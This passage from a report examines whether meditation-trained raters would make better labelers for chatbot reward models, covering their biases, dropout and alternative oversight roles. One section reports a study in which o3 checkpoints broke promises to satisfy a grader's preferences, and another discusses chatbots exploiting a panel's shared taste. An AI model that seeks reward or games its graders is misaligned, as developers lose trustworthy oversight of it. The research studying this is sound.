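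In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested whether the order in which people read moral dilemmas affects philosophers' judgments less than other people's. Order influenced philosophers about as much as it influenced two comparison groups. In a second study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they tried to create conditions in which expertise would help. They compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 people who had graduate degrees in other subjects.

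The dilemmas were versions of the trolley problem, which most philosophers know well. A runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In one case, someone saves them by flipping a switch that diverts the boxcar toward one other person, and in another, by pushing a hiker in front of it. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

People who read about the switch first rated flipping it 3.2 on average, on the good side of neutral. Those who had already read about the hiker, or about a similar case with a trapdoor, rated it 4.2, just on the bad side. The order also affected whether people saw a moral difference between flipping the switch and pushing the hiker. The share who rated the two actions the same was 24% when the switch came first and 45% when the hiker did.

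Philosophers showed about the same effect as everyone else. There was a slight trend toward a smaller effect among philosophers (p = 0.08), but a study this large would very probably have detected a substantial advantage. The effect was no smaller among philosophers who specialized in ethics, who said they were experts on these dilemmas, or who said they had held a stable opinion before the study. Among the ethics specialists, the share who gave both cases the same rating ranged from 26% to 56% depending on the order. This shift was larger than among other philosophers, but the difference could be due to chance.

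Participants also had to choose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. Program A saves 200 of them for certain, and Program B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Other participants read about the same kind of choice in terms of how many people would die. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options described deaths, and 32% when they described lives saved. The researchers assigned the wordings at random, so the two groups should have been alike. The share of philosophers whose answer depended on the wording was therefore at least

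$$0.79 - 0.32 = 0.47$$

Half of the participants were told to reflect by considering arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case. They had to wait 15 seconds before answering, and they spent about twice as long as the others on the trolley cases. Reflection changed some answers, as 39% of this group rated the two trolley cases the same, compared with 54% of the others. But it didn't make their answers any less dependent on order or wording.

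Some of these shifts may be more reasonable than they look. The two disease programs each save 200 people on average, so someone who cares only about the expected number of lives could see them as tied and let the wording decide. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200, in which case the two wordings describe different choices. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have affected the second scenario people read as strongly as the first, but its effect was weaker there.

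Order effects could be reasonable too. Reading about the hiker first might alert someone to a real problem with sacrificing one person for five, and lead them to judge the switch more harshly. But people who read about the switch first had the same information by the time they judged the hiker, and they were less likely to treat the cases alike. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that other researchers have since confirmed that order influences philosophers as much as laypeople.

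The most important reply in the proposal's defense is that philosophers train in argument, not in observing their experience. They are skilled at producing reasons, and producing reasons led Wilson's students to choose posters they later liked less. An experienced meditator might notice that a dilemma feels worse because the image of the hiker is still in mind. The philosophers' results don't rule that out, but they weaken the more general assumption that someone who has thought carefully about their values for years will apply them the same way when an irrelevant detail changes.

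They also raise a problem for treating a rater's considered opinion as the standard. In the 2012 study, the order of the dilemmas affected which general principles philosophers later endorsed. The later study didn't reproduce this for the principle the researchers were most interested in, that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect, but it did find an effect on a different principle. After reading about the trapdoor, 32% of philosophers said it was morally better to do necessary harm face to face than impersonally, compared with 22% of those who had read about pushing the hiker. If Tom revised his labels at the end of the day, after working out what he thinks kindness requires, his conclusion could likewise depend on which letters he had read that morning. A developer who wanted to use his revised labels would need to give other raters the same letters in a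 different order and see if they reached the same view.

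## What biases would a panel of trained observers bring?

Training could make each rater more consistent and still produce a worse panel, if the trained raters all shared the same bias. That bias could come from who signs up for the training, who finishes it, or how the training changes people. A developer can address a narrow pool of volunteers by recruiting more widely, but that won't help if the training itself changes what people value.

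### Who takes up meditation

Davies, Faschinger and colleagues used a national health survey to estimate that 18.3% of American adults, about 60 million people, meditated in 2022 (*Prevalence and 20-year trends in meditation, yoga, guided imagery and progressive relaxation*, 2024). About 61% of these meditators were women, and they differed from the adult population in other ways too.

| | Meditators | All US adults |
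|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 49% | 33% |
| Didn't finish high school | 4% | 11% |
| Aged 25 to 44 | 47% | 40% |
| Aged 65 or over | 13% | 17% |
| Hispanic | 12% | 17% |
| Live in the West | 29% | 24% |
| Live in the South | 33% | 38% |
| Saw a mental health professional in the past year | 26% | 13% |
| Moderate or severe psychological distress | 25% | 17% |

Some of these gaps may shrink, because over twenty years meditation spread faster than average among people over 65 and people who hadn't finished high school. Meditators are probably also richer than average. In the same survey, 23% of people in the highest income bracket practiced yoga, compared with 10.4% in the lowest, according to HealthDay's *Data from 2022 finds that nearly 1 in 6 American adults*.

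Choosing trained raters whose ages and education match the public's wouldn't remove whatever drew them to meditation. For example, meditators are twice as likely as all adults to have recently seen a mental health professional. People who are used to therapy might prefer a letter that talks about boundaries to one that just tells the brother no. The survey includes casual meditators, and people with thousands of hours of practice may be even more unusual.

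Religion and politics are harder to summarize because people use the word "meditation" for different things. Pew Research Center's *Spiritual activities* (2025) found that 23% of American adults meditate for spiritual reasons at least once a week. The share was 39% among members of historically Black Protestant churches, 38% among Buddhists and 34% among Latter-day Saints, and it was among the lowest for Jewish and religiously unaffiliated Americans. For some of these people, meditating may mean reflecting on scripture rather than watching their thoughts come and go.

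In an older Pew Research Center survey, 67% of people with no religion who meditated several times a year were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and 17% were Republicans or leaned Republican. Among evangelical Protestants who meditated that often, the figures were 38% and 48%. Religion may explain much of this difference, since Americans without a religion tend to lean Democratic whether or not they meditate. But the difference still means that meditators have no single political slant. A panel from a secular meditation center would probably lean left, but one from a church group might not.

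### Who finishes the training

Many people who start a meditation course don't finish. Face-to-face mindfulness courses lose about 19% of participants on average and up to 38%, according to research cited in *Effects of a combined nature-based and audio-based virtual mindfulness intervention*, and online courses have lost as many as 59%. *Mindfulness-Based Programs for Patients With Cancer via eHealth and Mobile Health* cites a similar range for online courses, though the lowest dropout rate was 7.7%.

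*A Self-Guided Mobile Mindfulness Intervention Embedded in Daily Routines* reports a trial of a phone-based program in which final results were missing for 60% of the 344 people assigned to practice mindfulness, compared with 30% of people in the two comparison groups. Something about the practice, or the effort it took, seems to have discouraged people.

Some participants with missing results have still finished the course. In *Being Mindful at University*, about half of 692 students did not complete the final tests. Of these, 161 answered a short follow-up survey, and 47 of them had finished the course. Good teaching may also reduce dropout. In *Virtual group–based mindfulness for autistic adults*, 31 of 34 participants attended at least four of the six live sessions. A company that paid its raters to attend would probably have a lower dropout rate than a free app.

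Dropout biases a panel only if the people who leave would have judged differently from those who stay. Suppose 100 raters start a course, and half like gentle answers while half like blunt ones. If 80% of the first group and 60% of the second finish, the panel has 40 raters who like gentle answers and 30 who like blunt ones. The share who like gentle answers has risen from 50% to 57%, though no one has changed their mind.

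It isn't clear whether people who finish the training differ in their moral views from those who quit. In the phone-based trial, people who finished didn't differ from the others in age or in their psychological state at the start. In Thomson and Van Hedger's trial, those who dropped out had been more anxious and depressed. Neither comparison included moral views. A developer could find out by having everyone label the same pairs of responses before the course, then comparing the labels of those who finished with those of people who quit.

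Dropout would almost certainly matter when the panel judges advice about meditation. Davies and colleagues cite studies in which about 10% of meditators had prolonged bad experiences, and these people have good reason to stop meditating. If the panel were judging a chatbot's recommendation that a distressed user meditate, it might contain hardly anyone who knew from experience that meditation can go wrong.

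The type of practice may also affect who stays. In *Effects of Mindfulness Meditation Duration and Type on Well-being*, the odds of dropping out were 2.54 times as high for people assigned to meditate while moving as for those who sat still. The researchers hadn't expected this and advise caution. If the finding is right, seated and walking meditation courses would produce somewhat different panels from the same applicants.

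### Less guilt and fewer amends

Training could also change people's values. *Mindfulness meditation reduces guilt and prosocial reparation* (Hafenbrack, LaPalme and Solal, 2022) reports eight experiments, with more than 1,400 people, on whether meditation makes people less inclined to make amends for harm they have done.

The Foster School of Business' *Got Guilt?* describes how researchers began by testing whether meditation reduces guilt. Participants wrote about either something that had made them feel guilty or the previous day. Some then listened to a guided meditation on the sensations of breathing, while others listened to a different recording. The meditators felt less guilty than the others.

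In a later experiment, participants divided an imaginary $100 between a birthday gift for someone they had wronged, a charity for flood victims in Africa, and themselves. Those who had meditated gave about 17% less to the person they had wronged, according to the University of Washington's *Mindfulness meditation can reduce guilt leading to unintended negative social consequences* (2022). In another experiment, meditation weakened the link between doing wrong and wanting to make amends, and reduced guilt explained this better than changes in other emotions did.

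Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they missed their sister's wedding and asks whether they need to apologize. A rater who has just meditated might find a reply that urges the user to make amends heavy-handed, and prefer one that tells them to forgive themselves. If everyone on the panel meditates before work, all their labels could shift this way.

That is a guess, because Hafenbrack and colleagues measured what people would do about their own wrongs, not what they would advise a stranger to do. The participants had just listened to one recording, so the effect might wear off within the hour or differ in people who have practiced for years. The money was also imaginary, at least in the birthday experiment.

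It is also debatable whether less guilt makes someone a worse judge. A rater who feels guilty about once turning down a relative may judge the short refusal in the brother's case unfairly, and a few minutes of breathing exercises might help. The same exercises could harm their judgment of the wedding question, where guilt is part of what the user is asking about. A developer would need to test both kinds of question before concluding that a calmer panel judges better.

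Not all meditation has this effect. In the last of the eight experiments, people who did a loving-kindness meditation, which directs warm wishes toward others, were more willing to make amends than people who focused on their breath. *Meditating away a guilty conscience*, in INSEAD Knowledge, recommends loving-kindness as a way to feel better without losing the desire to make amends. That may be good advice, but the experiment compared two meditations, so it can't show whether loving-kindness leaves people as willing to make amends as they would have been without meditating. In 2020, Hafenbrack and another team had reported that mindfulness makes people more helpful. The two findings could both be true if mindfulness increases helpfulness in general but reduces the help that people give out of guilt.

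### Feeling less biased than other people

A trained panel might also become too sure of itself. Gebauer and colleagues (2018), in *Mind-Body Practices and the Self*, followed 93 yoga students from eight German schools for 15 weeks. The students answered the same questions after some classes and at times when they hadn't done yoga for at least 24 hours.

After a class, yoga students rated their yoga skills further above the average student's in their class, by 0.15 standard deviations. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on communal narcissism, an inflated sense of one's good influence on others. One of the statements they rated was "I am going to bring peace and justice to the world."

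The second experiment is closer to the proposal. It followed 162 experienced meditators for four weeks and compared their answers after a loving-kindness meditation with their answers at other times. The meditators rated themselves against the average participant on ten qualities, including being caring, free from envy and "free from bias". Their combined score was 0.13 standard deviations higher after meditating, enough to move an average person to about the 55th percentile. Their communal narcissism hardly changed.

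Gebauer and colleagues compared people with themselves, so the kind of person who takes up yoga can't explain these results. The effects were also no smaller in people with more years of practice. Another team repeated both experiments in Canada, with 97 yoga students and 300 university students, and self-enhancement rose again (*Mind-Body Practices and Self-Enhancement*). Gebauer and colleagues think that practicing a skill makes it more central to people's identity, which leads them to overrate themselves at it, but the Canadian results were less clear about the reason.

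*How Would the Buddha Rate on Rosenberg's Self-Esteem Scale?* (2019), a critical commentary, disputes both the measures and what Gebauer and colleagues meant by a quiet ego. The objection is reasonable for some of the questionnaire items. Someone who feels more positive about themselves after meditating may have become kinder to themselves rather than more conceited. If they say they are more caring than usual, that may also be true for the next half hour.

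The online supplement, *Yoga and Meditation Boost Self-Enhancement*, describes two tests that could have shown whether people were wrong about themselves. One asked how familiar they were with various terms, some of which the researchers had made up, such as "vipannana meditation". The other compared people's scores on an emotional intelligence test with how well they thought they had done. Meditation had no significant effect on either. Both tests were rather unreliable and could have missed a small effect, but they provide no good evidence that meditation makes people more mistaken about what they know.

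In the Association for Psychological Science's *Yoga and Meditation May Enhance, Not Diminish, Our Sense of Self*, Gebauer argues that a little overconfidence isn't bad, because it gives people energy and a reason to keep practicing. That may be true of yoga students, but a rater who feels unusually free from bias could be slower to accept that they favor long answers, and could trust their own impression of a reply over a colleague's objection.

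In three studies reported in *An Exploration of Spiritual Superiority*, Vonk and Visser (2021) examined a stronger form of this attitude: whether people with spiritual training tend to feel wiser or more aware than others. They suggest that people can come to depend on their spiritual achievements for self-worth, as others do on success at work. In a passage quoted by Ernst (2020) in *Energy healing aura reading mindfulness and meditation correlate with narcissism*, they point out that spiritual matters are "elusive to external objective standards", so it is easy to imagine progress. Introspection in general is also hard to check against such standards, so people can easily imagine progress in it too.

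Vonk and Visser think training may make people feel superior, but also that people who already feel superior may like the idea of exploring their own thoughts at length. In the second case, the bias would come from who volunteers, and a developer could screen for it. The studies covered energy healing and aura reading as well as mindfulness, so they may not describe people who have taken a plain course in attention. Still, Vonk warns in SPSP's *Fine line between spirituality and narcissism* that people can start to feel that anyone who disagrees with them just doesn't understand, and that warning applies to any panel that a company praises for its self-knowledge.

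### Doctrine and teachers

Many meditation traditions teach not only technique but also that anger and craving cause suffering and that people should learn to let go of them. Jon Kabat-Zinn, who developed Mindfulness-Based Stress Reduction, considers the Buddhist idea of not clinging to anything as "me" or "mine" central to how his course works.

A doctrine like this could affect labels. Suppose a user writes that they are furious because their employer has been underpaying them. One response helps them calm down and accept what they can't control, and the other explains how to file a wage claim. A rater who has spent years learning to let go of anger might prefer the first. They may have good reasons, but the developer would be building one tradition's ethics into the chatbot, perhaps unintentionally.

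Removing the ethical doctrine from meditation training wouldn't make the training neutral. In an interview for PsyPost's *Mindfulness meditation reduces prosocial reparative behaviors* (2022), Hafenbrack said that much of today's practice has lost the teaching that encouraged people to treat others well and consider the consequences of their actions. If a breathing exercise reduces guilt, that teaching might have offset the effect. A developer would therefore have to choose between a technique that comes with an ethical doctrine and one that may have ethical side effects without it.

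Loyalty to a teacher raises a similar problem, as it may have done in Titchener's laboratory. Raters who share an admired teacher may decide difficult cases by what they think the teacher would say, so the ratings of a 25-person panel could reflect one person's opinion. If the teacher has views about AI or sells meditation courses, students might also hesitate to give ratings that contradict those views or hurt the business.

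### How much slant can a panel afford?

Whether these biases outweigh the benefits of training depends on their size. Suppose a developer wants to know how harmful the public would find a response, on a scale from 0 to 100, and uses the average score from a panel. The expected squared error of that average is

$$\text{squared error} = b^2 + \frac{t^2 + s^2}{n}$$

Here $b$ is the panel's slant, or how far people of this kind differ from the public on average, $t$ is the spread between raters' settled opinions, $s$ is the random noise in each rater's score, and $n$ is the number of raters. Dividing by $n$ works only if the raters are independent apart from their shared slant. Taking the square root gives the typical error in points.

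Training that improves people's self-knowledge should mainly reduce $s$. The values below are invented, with $t$ set at 15 throughout.

| | Noise ($s$) | Slant ($b$) | Raters ($n$) | Squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained panel | 20 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| Trained panel | 10 | 6 | 25 | 36 + 13 = 49 | 7 |
| Larger untrained panel | 20 | 0 | 48 | 13 | 3.6 |

In this example, training halves each rater's noise, but the trained panel does worse because its 6-point slant adds 36 points of squared error and training removes only 12. The trained panel would do better only if its slant were below about 3.5 points, the square root of 12. The developer could get the same reduction in noise by hiring 23 more untrained raters.

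Adding more raters doesn't reduce the slant. With 1,000 trained raters, the typical error would still be about 6 points, compared with less than 1 point for 1,000 untrained raters. A slant of several points is plausible, since the more consistent half of Ghafouri and colleagues' raters gave harm scores 13 points higher than the less consistent half.

The example favors the untrained panel by assuming it has no slant. Real untrained raters have slants too, since most of them are online workers and not a random sample of the public. If the untrained panel had a slant of 4 points, its typical error would rise to 6.4, and the trained panel would have the smaller error with any slant below about 5.3. The choice between the panels depends on how their slants compare, and nobody has measured the slant of a trained panel.

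A developer could measure a trained panel's bias by asking a representative sample of the public to score some of the same responses. If the panel were always 6 points too lenient, the developer could adjust its scores by 6 points. But the bias probably varies by topic. A panel might be lenient about missed weddings, strict about angry messages and close to the public on medicine, so a single correction would make some scores worse.

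Recruiting from several schools of meditation could also help. Suppose the schools' slants are typically about 6 points in size, are unrelated to each other, and average out to zero. A panel drawn equally from four schools would then have an expected squared slant of 36 ÷ 4, or 9, and a typical error of about 4.7, which is slightly better than the untrained panel of the same size. The mixed panel would still have any slant that the schools share, such as one that comes from meditating at all.

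Agreement within the panel wouldn't reveal its biases. If a shared teacher reduced the spread of opinions from 15 points to 5, the trained raters would agree much more closely but would still typically differ from the public by 6.4 points.

### Whose judgment should the panel give?

These calculations apply only if the developer wants to know what the public thinks. If the developer wants raters to apply its own taste, a panel that differs from the public but matches the developer has no harmful bias. So the case for a selected panel depends on which of Coyne's roles the raters have: extending the designers' judgment, giving evidence, or holding authority.

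| Raters' role | Whom to choose | Would trained observers suit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Yes, if they share the designers' taste |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Only if training helps them get the facts right |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Probably not |
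| Authority | A random or representative sample | Not if they volunteered because they meditate |

A company has the most freedom when raters extend its own judgment. Coyne thinks using raters this way often makes sense for questions of style, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, because the company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks. The letters to the brother are partly a matter of style, so a company that liked the trained panel's taste could reasonably use the panel. It would still have to check the panel's labels against its own, and it could do the same with raters who had never meditated.

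If raters give evidence about harm, their backgrounds matter more. Coyne draws on the idea that people in certain situations notice harms that outsiders miss. A well-educated, fairly well-off panel might not see how a cheerful reply about budgeting would sound to someone who can't pay the rent, and more self-knowledge wouldn't help them see it.

Coyne thinks raters should have authority on questions such as whether a chatbot should take a side in a political controversy. That authority comes partly from their being a random or representative group, and partly from the company's agreement to accept their decisions. Picking people who meditate undermines it by making the group less representative. A company could instead choose members of the public at random and then train them, much as a court instructs a jury. Coyne mentions the philosopher David Estlund's view that people have reason to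 accept a jury's verdict both because jurors are chosen at random and because juries tend to get things right.

But instructing a jury takes minutes, while a meditation course takes weeks. If a third of the group dropped out, or the course changed the members' values, the group would no longer represent the public. Coyne also argues that companies suppress raters' independence by training them to judge from worked examples or overruling them when they disagree. A meditation course chosen by the company could also suppress raters' independence, but less visibly.

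A company could also use the panel dishonestly. It could choose the observers, their teacher and the doctrine, then say that it had left moral questions to a panel of wise and impartial observers. Coyne calls this misattribution and compares it to what other philosophers call "agency laundering". If the chatbot then caused harm, the panel would seem to share the blame for decisions that were largely the company's.

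Coyne mainly recommends that developers stop using one group of raters for everything. A developer who followed this advice might ask trained observers about tone, pharmacists about doses and a random sample of the public about politics. The trained panel's slant would then affect only the questions it was hired to answer. Food companies limit trained tasters in a similar way, using them only to describe a product. Coyne also calls for interviews and phenomenological studies of what rating is like. A company could run these with its ordinary raters, without choosing them for their self-knowledge.

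### When a chatbot learns the panel's taste

A reward model trained on a panel's labels learns the panel's biases along with its good judgment. Training a chatbot on the reward model's scores may then teach it to seek whatever earns approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because seeking a high score and trying to help produce the same behavior as long as helping earns the high score.

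The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. They took saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training, then trained each copy further on one of two sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. The model then faced a coding task in which it had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and breaking it to finish.

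| Saved copy of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late copy followed the grader far more closely than the early one, even though its developers supposedly wanted the opposite. Across 14 coding tests, models also tended to follow the grader more as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied by test.

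Nobody has run this experiment with a reward model based on a panel's moral judgments. Højmark and colleagues count reward models as graders, but they mostly tested coding tasks. They also think a model may take its grader into account in some situations but not others. The late copy had no safety training, unlike the chatbots that companies release.

A chatbot could learn to exploit a trained panel's shared taste. Suppose the raters like replies that acknowledge the user's feelings before giving advice, because such replies usually reflect careful thought. A chatbot could learn to open every reply with a calm remark about feelings without thinking any more carefully. Untrained raters also have shared tastes that a model can exploit, such as a liking for confident answers. A trained panel's labels would be steadier, but that wouldn't prevent the problem, because random noise already largely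 averages out when a reward model learns from many labels. The panel's shared taste might also be easier to learn.

The same panel would also struggle to notice the problem, because a chatbot trained to please the panel would probably do well on the panel's tests. A developer who used trained observers to label the training data would therefore need other people to judge the finished model, either observers with different backgrounds and teachers or people with no such training.

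## Which oversight jobs could trained observers do, and what else would do them?

A panel's shared taste does the most harm when its members' votes become training data. Trained observers could instead do jobs that depend less on their values. They could explain labels, interview ordinary raters, flag comparisons on which they have no real view, or review an AI system's work while watching for signs that they are tired or that the system is flattering them. Each job needs a different skill, and most have a cheaper alternative.

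### Casting votes

Preference labeling depends on the panel's values more than any other job does, because each vote is a value judgment. The panel fails if its labels differ from those the company or the public would give.

The closest precedent is a project that trained raters in ethics rather than introspection. *PLLuM* (2025) describes a family of Polish language models whose developers assigned all prompts on controversial or toxic topics to raters from one institute, who had extra training in ethical annotation and safety auditing. It credits the project's recruitment and training with providing a basis for high agreement. But agreement among colleagues who took the same training doesn't show whether Polish users would have rated the responses the same way.

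### Writing the reasons behind labels

Explaining labels depends somewhat less on shared values, since a rater can accurately explain a choice the developer would have made differently. But the rater needs to know what influenced the choice, and the people choosing stockings did not know what had influenced theirs.

Developers can use written reasons to train AI judges, models that write out their reasoning before choosing between two responses. An AI judge can pick the right response for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. The judge correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to a clinical one, but only because the sympathetic reply has bullet points.

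Such mistakes may matter a great deal in training. Lai and colleagues compared two judges that matched human labels about equally often on one test (74.7% and 74.1%). The first gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices and the second for 40%. A chatbot kept improving when trained on the second judge's scores but got much worse when trained on the first's. Two judges are too few to show that their reasons caused the difference. But the researchers also trained judges to give sound reasons, and those judges produced better chatbots than judges trained on labels alone.

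Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared judges' reasons with those of human experts. In one case, a user wanted advertisements of no more than 100 characters. The expert made four points, one of them that the first response broke the limit. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the same response as the expert but made none of these points, and praised the response's emojis. Even the best models recovered only about 40% of the experts' points. Wang and colleagues then trained a judge with the reward

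$$R = R_{\text{reasons}} \times R_{\text{choice}}$$

where $R_{\text{choice}}$ is 1 if the judge makes the same choice as the human and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{reasons}}$ rises with how well its reasons match the human's.

Now suppose Tom picks the warm letter because of its tidy list, but writes that he picked it because it was kinder. A judge that picks the same letter gets the full reward if it cites kindness, even if it was also following the list, and no reward if it cites the list, because that reason doesn't match Tom's. Training would teach the judge to repeat Tom's mistaken explanation. A developer who then looked for a bias toward lists in the judge's reasons wouldn't find one.

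Tom's explanation could also be useful, because kindness is a better reason to pick a letter than a tidy list, and a judge that learned to look for kindness might choose better than Tom does. If the developer wants a justification for a good choice, the rater needs to argue well, and introspection matters little. But if the developer wants to learn what influenced the rater in order to correct for it, a plausible but false reason is worse than none.

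Wang and colleagues' method keeps concrete points backed by evidence and discards general subjective statements. If Tom wrote that he felt relieved when he saw the list, it might discard the most informative thing he said. They also cite research suggesting that asking for reasons makes raters more careful. That is plausible when raters are checking a character limit, but in Wilson's poster experiment, giving reasons led people to make choices they later liked less. A developer can reduce this risk by recording the rater's vote before asking for reasons.

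How convincing a reason sounds is little help in judging whether it is true. *PALMs* (2026) had a model write six reasons for the chosen answer in each comparison and six for the rejected one. A better check is to compare Tom's reasons with his choices across many pairs, as Morris's method would.

Developers may not need raters to write reasons. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) used a model to reconstruct them. They gave it texts that people had already rated, such as short stories, and had it reason to a rating 16 times for each text. They kept the first line of reasoning that ended in the human rating, which they call an inferred thinking trace, and used these traces to train a smaller AI judge. The judge's average agreement with human ratings rose from 0.197 to 0.281, on a scale where 1 means it ranks the texts exactly as people do. The improvement came from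 the traces, since training on the ratings alone gave 0.191.

Zhang and colleagues describe the traces as high-fidelity proxies for human reasoning, but they compared only the ratings. Suppose the model considers the two letters 16 times and picks the warm one 12 times, citing kindness in 11 cases and the list in one. Keeping only the attempts that match Tom's vote for the warm letter removes the four in which the model picked the short refusal. The first remaining trace still has an 11 in 12 chance of citing kindness, whatever Tom's reason was. Traces can therefore make an AI judge more accurate without showing why people chose as they did.

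The method did worst on rating how engaging a story was, a task where people's own reactions matter most. Agreement fell from 0.275 to 0.048, though Zhang and colleagues suspect that a shortage of good data was the cause. To get closer to raters' real reasons, they suggest showing raters several AI-written explanations and asking which fits best. Choosing an explanation would be much quicker than writing one, but people may accept an explanation just because it is offered.

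### Interviewing other raters

Trained observers might be more useful interviewing raters than labeling responses themselves. If raters understand "helpful" differently, an interviewer can find that out before the company buys thousands of labels. The interviewer's own values matter less, because other people provide the labels.

Survey designers do this with cognitive interviews, in which people answer draft questions and describe how they understood them. According to *What do you think it means?*, the interviewer can ask people to think aloud, or can ask follow-up questions such as what a term means to them. *Thinking-aloud methodology applied to health questionnaire development and validation* adds that people thinking aloud should report their thoughts without analyzing them, because explaining or justifying thoughts can distort their sequence.

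These interviews do find real problems. Maitland (2015) tested whether several methods of checking survey questions could predict problems in actual surveys. Cognitive interviews helped predict whether people gave adequate answers, asked for clarification or skipped the question, but not how long they took to answer. A standard appraisal form, which reviewers fill in without interviewing anyone, helped predict all four. *Evaluating survey questions* found that different testing methods often identified different questions as the worst, though the results of cognitive interviews agreed considerably with estimates of the questions' validity.

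An interviewer's most important skill is to avoid suggesting the answer. In *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence* (2025), Conrad, Davis and colleagues analyzed 67 interviews about a health questionnaire. One question asked how important it was that people be judged by their own actions and not their relatives'. In some interviews, the interviewer then asked an open question about whom people had pictured doing the judging. In others, the interviewer asked whether they had thought mainly of strangers, an interpretation the researchers considered unlikely.

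Across the questionnaire, people at least partly accepted the unlikely interpretation 45.2% of the time when the interviewer suggested it, but gave it themselves only 22.8% of the time when asked open questions. Recognizing an interpretation is easier than recalling one, but Conrad and colleagues think this doesn't explain the gap because people had so little time to forget. When the interviewer suggested the interpretation, people without a bachelor's degree accepted it 53% of the time, compared with 31% for graduates. An interviewer who asks leading questions could therefore misrepresent some groups of raters more than others.

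Interviewers seem to do better when they limit their probing. Conrad's *Cognitive Interviewing* describes an earlier experiment in which some interviewers asked only about difficulties that people had mentioned, while others probed whenever they thought it appropriate. The first group found fewer problems, but judges agreed about them more often. In a separate study, larger samples consistently revealed serious problems that small ones missed. A company might therefore learn more from many short interviews than from a few long ones.

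None of this research shows that interviewers need to meditate. People who conduct elicitation interviews already practice asking neutral questions, so they may have some of the skill needed. A company could test whether the interviews helped by giving some new raters the old instructions and others the revised ones. If they did, the second group should agree more often about what the instructions mean.

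AI can also revise instructions. Zhang and colleagues had a model rewrite vague scoring guides using the inferred traces, and average agreement between AI judges and people rose from 0.316 to 0.361. They didn't test whether the new guides helped human raters.

### Asking ordinary people what they value

Interviews can also collect values directly, so a representative sample of the public could do some of the work intended for a trained panel. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 interview 500 Americans who were representative in age, sex and politics. Each person read a difficult message to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl thinking about an abortion, and said what the chatbot should take into account.

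If someone answered with a slogan, GPT-4 asked what they paid attention to when making such choices, or about a time they had lived by that value. It then summarized the answers on a "values card". One participant valued helping the girl find more experienced people in her life who could give her perspective. Participants also read AI-written stories about someone moving from one value to another and voted on whether that person had become wiser. Their votes linked 85 values into a map with 100 connections.

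The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% of participants ended up with a card. Ordinary people can evidently describe their values in some detail without weeks of training, but the descriptions may not be accurate. Most participants agreed that their values expressed what they cared about, yet people in choice blindness experiments endorse choices they never made. Researchers could check for a similar effect here by showing some participants a stranger's card as if it were their own. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could also affect the result.

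*Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) describes a later project that used a role-playing game to learn about people's attitudes to privacy. A few days after playing, the players answered ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would scan a QR code outside a café to get a discount, and the researchers compared the answers with an AI model's predictions. This comparison is a stronger check than asking people whether a summary sounds right, though the players might not do what they say they would.

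*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) reports a study in which an AI inferred the values of 20 people who had chatted with it for a month. The AI's predictions matched their questionnaire answers moderately well, but it overestimated how much they valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition. Afterward, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses apparent understanding to mislead people. Someone who feels understood may also be slower to correct a mistaken account of their values.

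Even with an accurate account of people's values, a person or a model still has to apply those values to each case to decide which letter is better. Two people who both value honesty and tact could disagree about the brother.

### Flagging choices that mean nothing

A rater who recognizes that they have no view on a pair of responses can flag it instead of giving the developer an arbitrary label. Shared values matter little for this job, although if one group of raters flagged far more pairs than another, discarding those pairs would change whose views count.

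The best evidence that training could help is the gain on the memory test in Baird's meditation trial, but knowing that you have forgotten a word is different from knowing that you have no preference between two responses.

A developer could test the skill by having raters flag the pairs where they have no firm view, choose an answer anyway, and judge all the pairs again later. Suppose Ruth has a firm view on 70 of 100 pairs and repeats her answer on 95% of them. She guesses on the other 30 and repeats her answer on half of them.

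| How Ruth flags pairs | Same answer again, flagged pairs | Same answer again, other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 81.5% | 81.5% |
| She flags 20 of her guesses and 10 firm views | 65% | 89% |
| She flags exactly the 30 guesses | 50% | 95% |

If training improves the skill, it should widen the gap between the two columns.

Changing the answer format may achieve much of the same benefit. *TaP* (2025) gave raters a "Tie" option. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) tested a format that records hesitation as well as preference. Raters using it agreed 17.9% more than raters who had to pick a side, and took 15.7% less time. But only five people used each format, so one or two careful raters could account for the difference. Agreement is also hard to compare between formats that offer different answers.

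### Catching an AI system's mistakes

Shared values matter least in reviewing an AI system's work when the mistakes are factual. The reviewer needs to know enough to spot an error, and to notice when they are approving something because they are tired or because it sounds confident.

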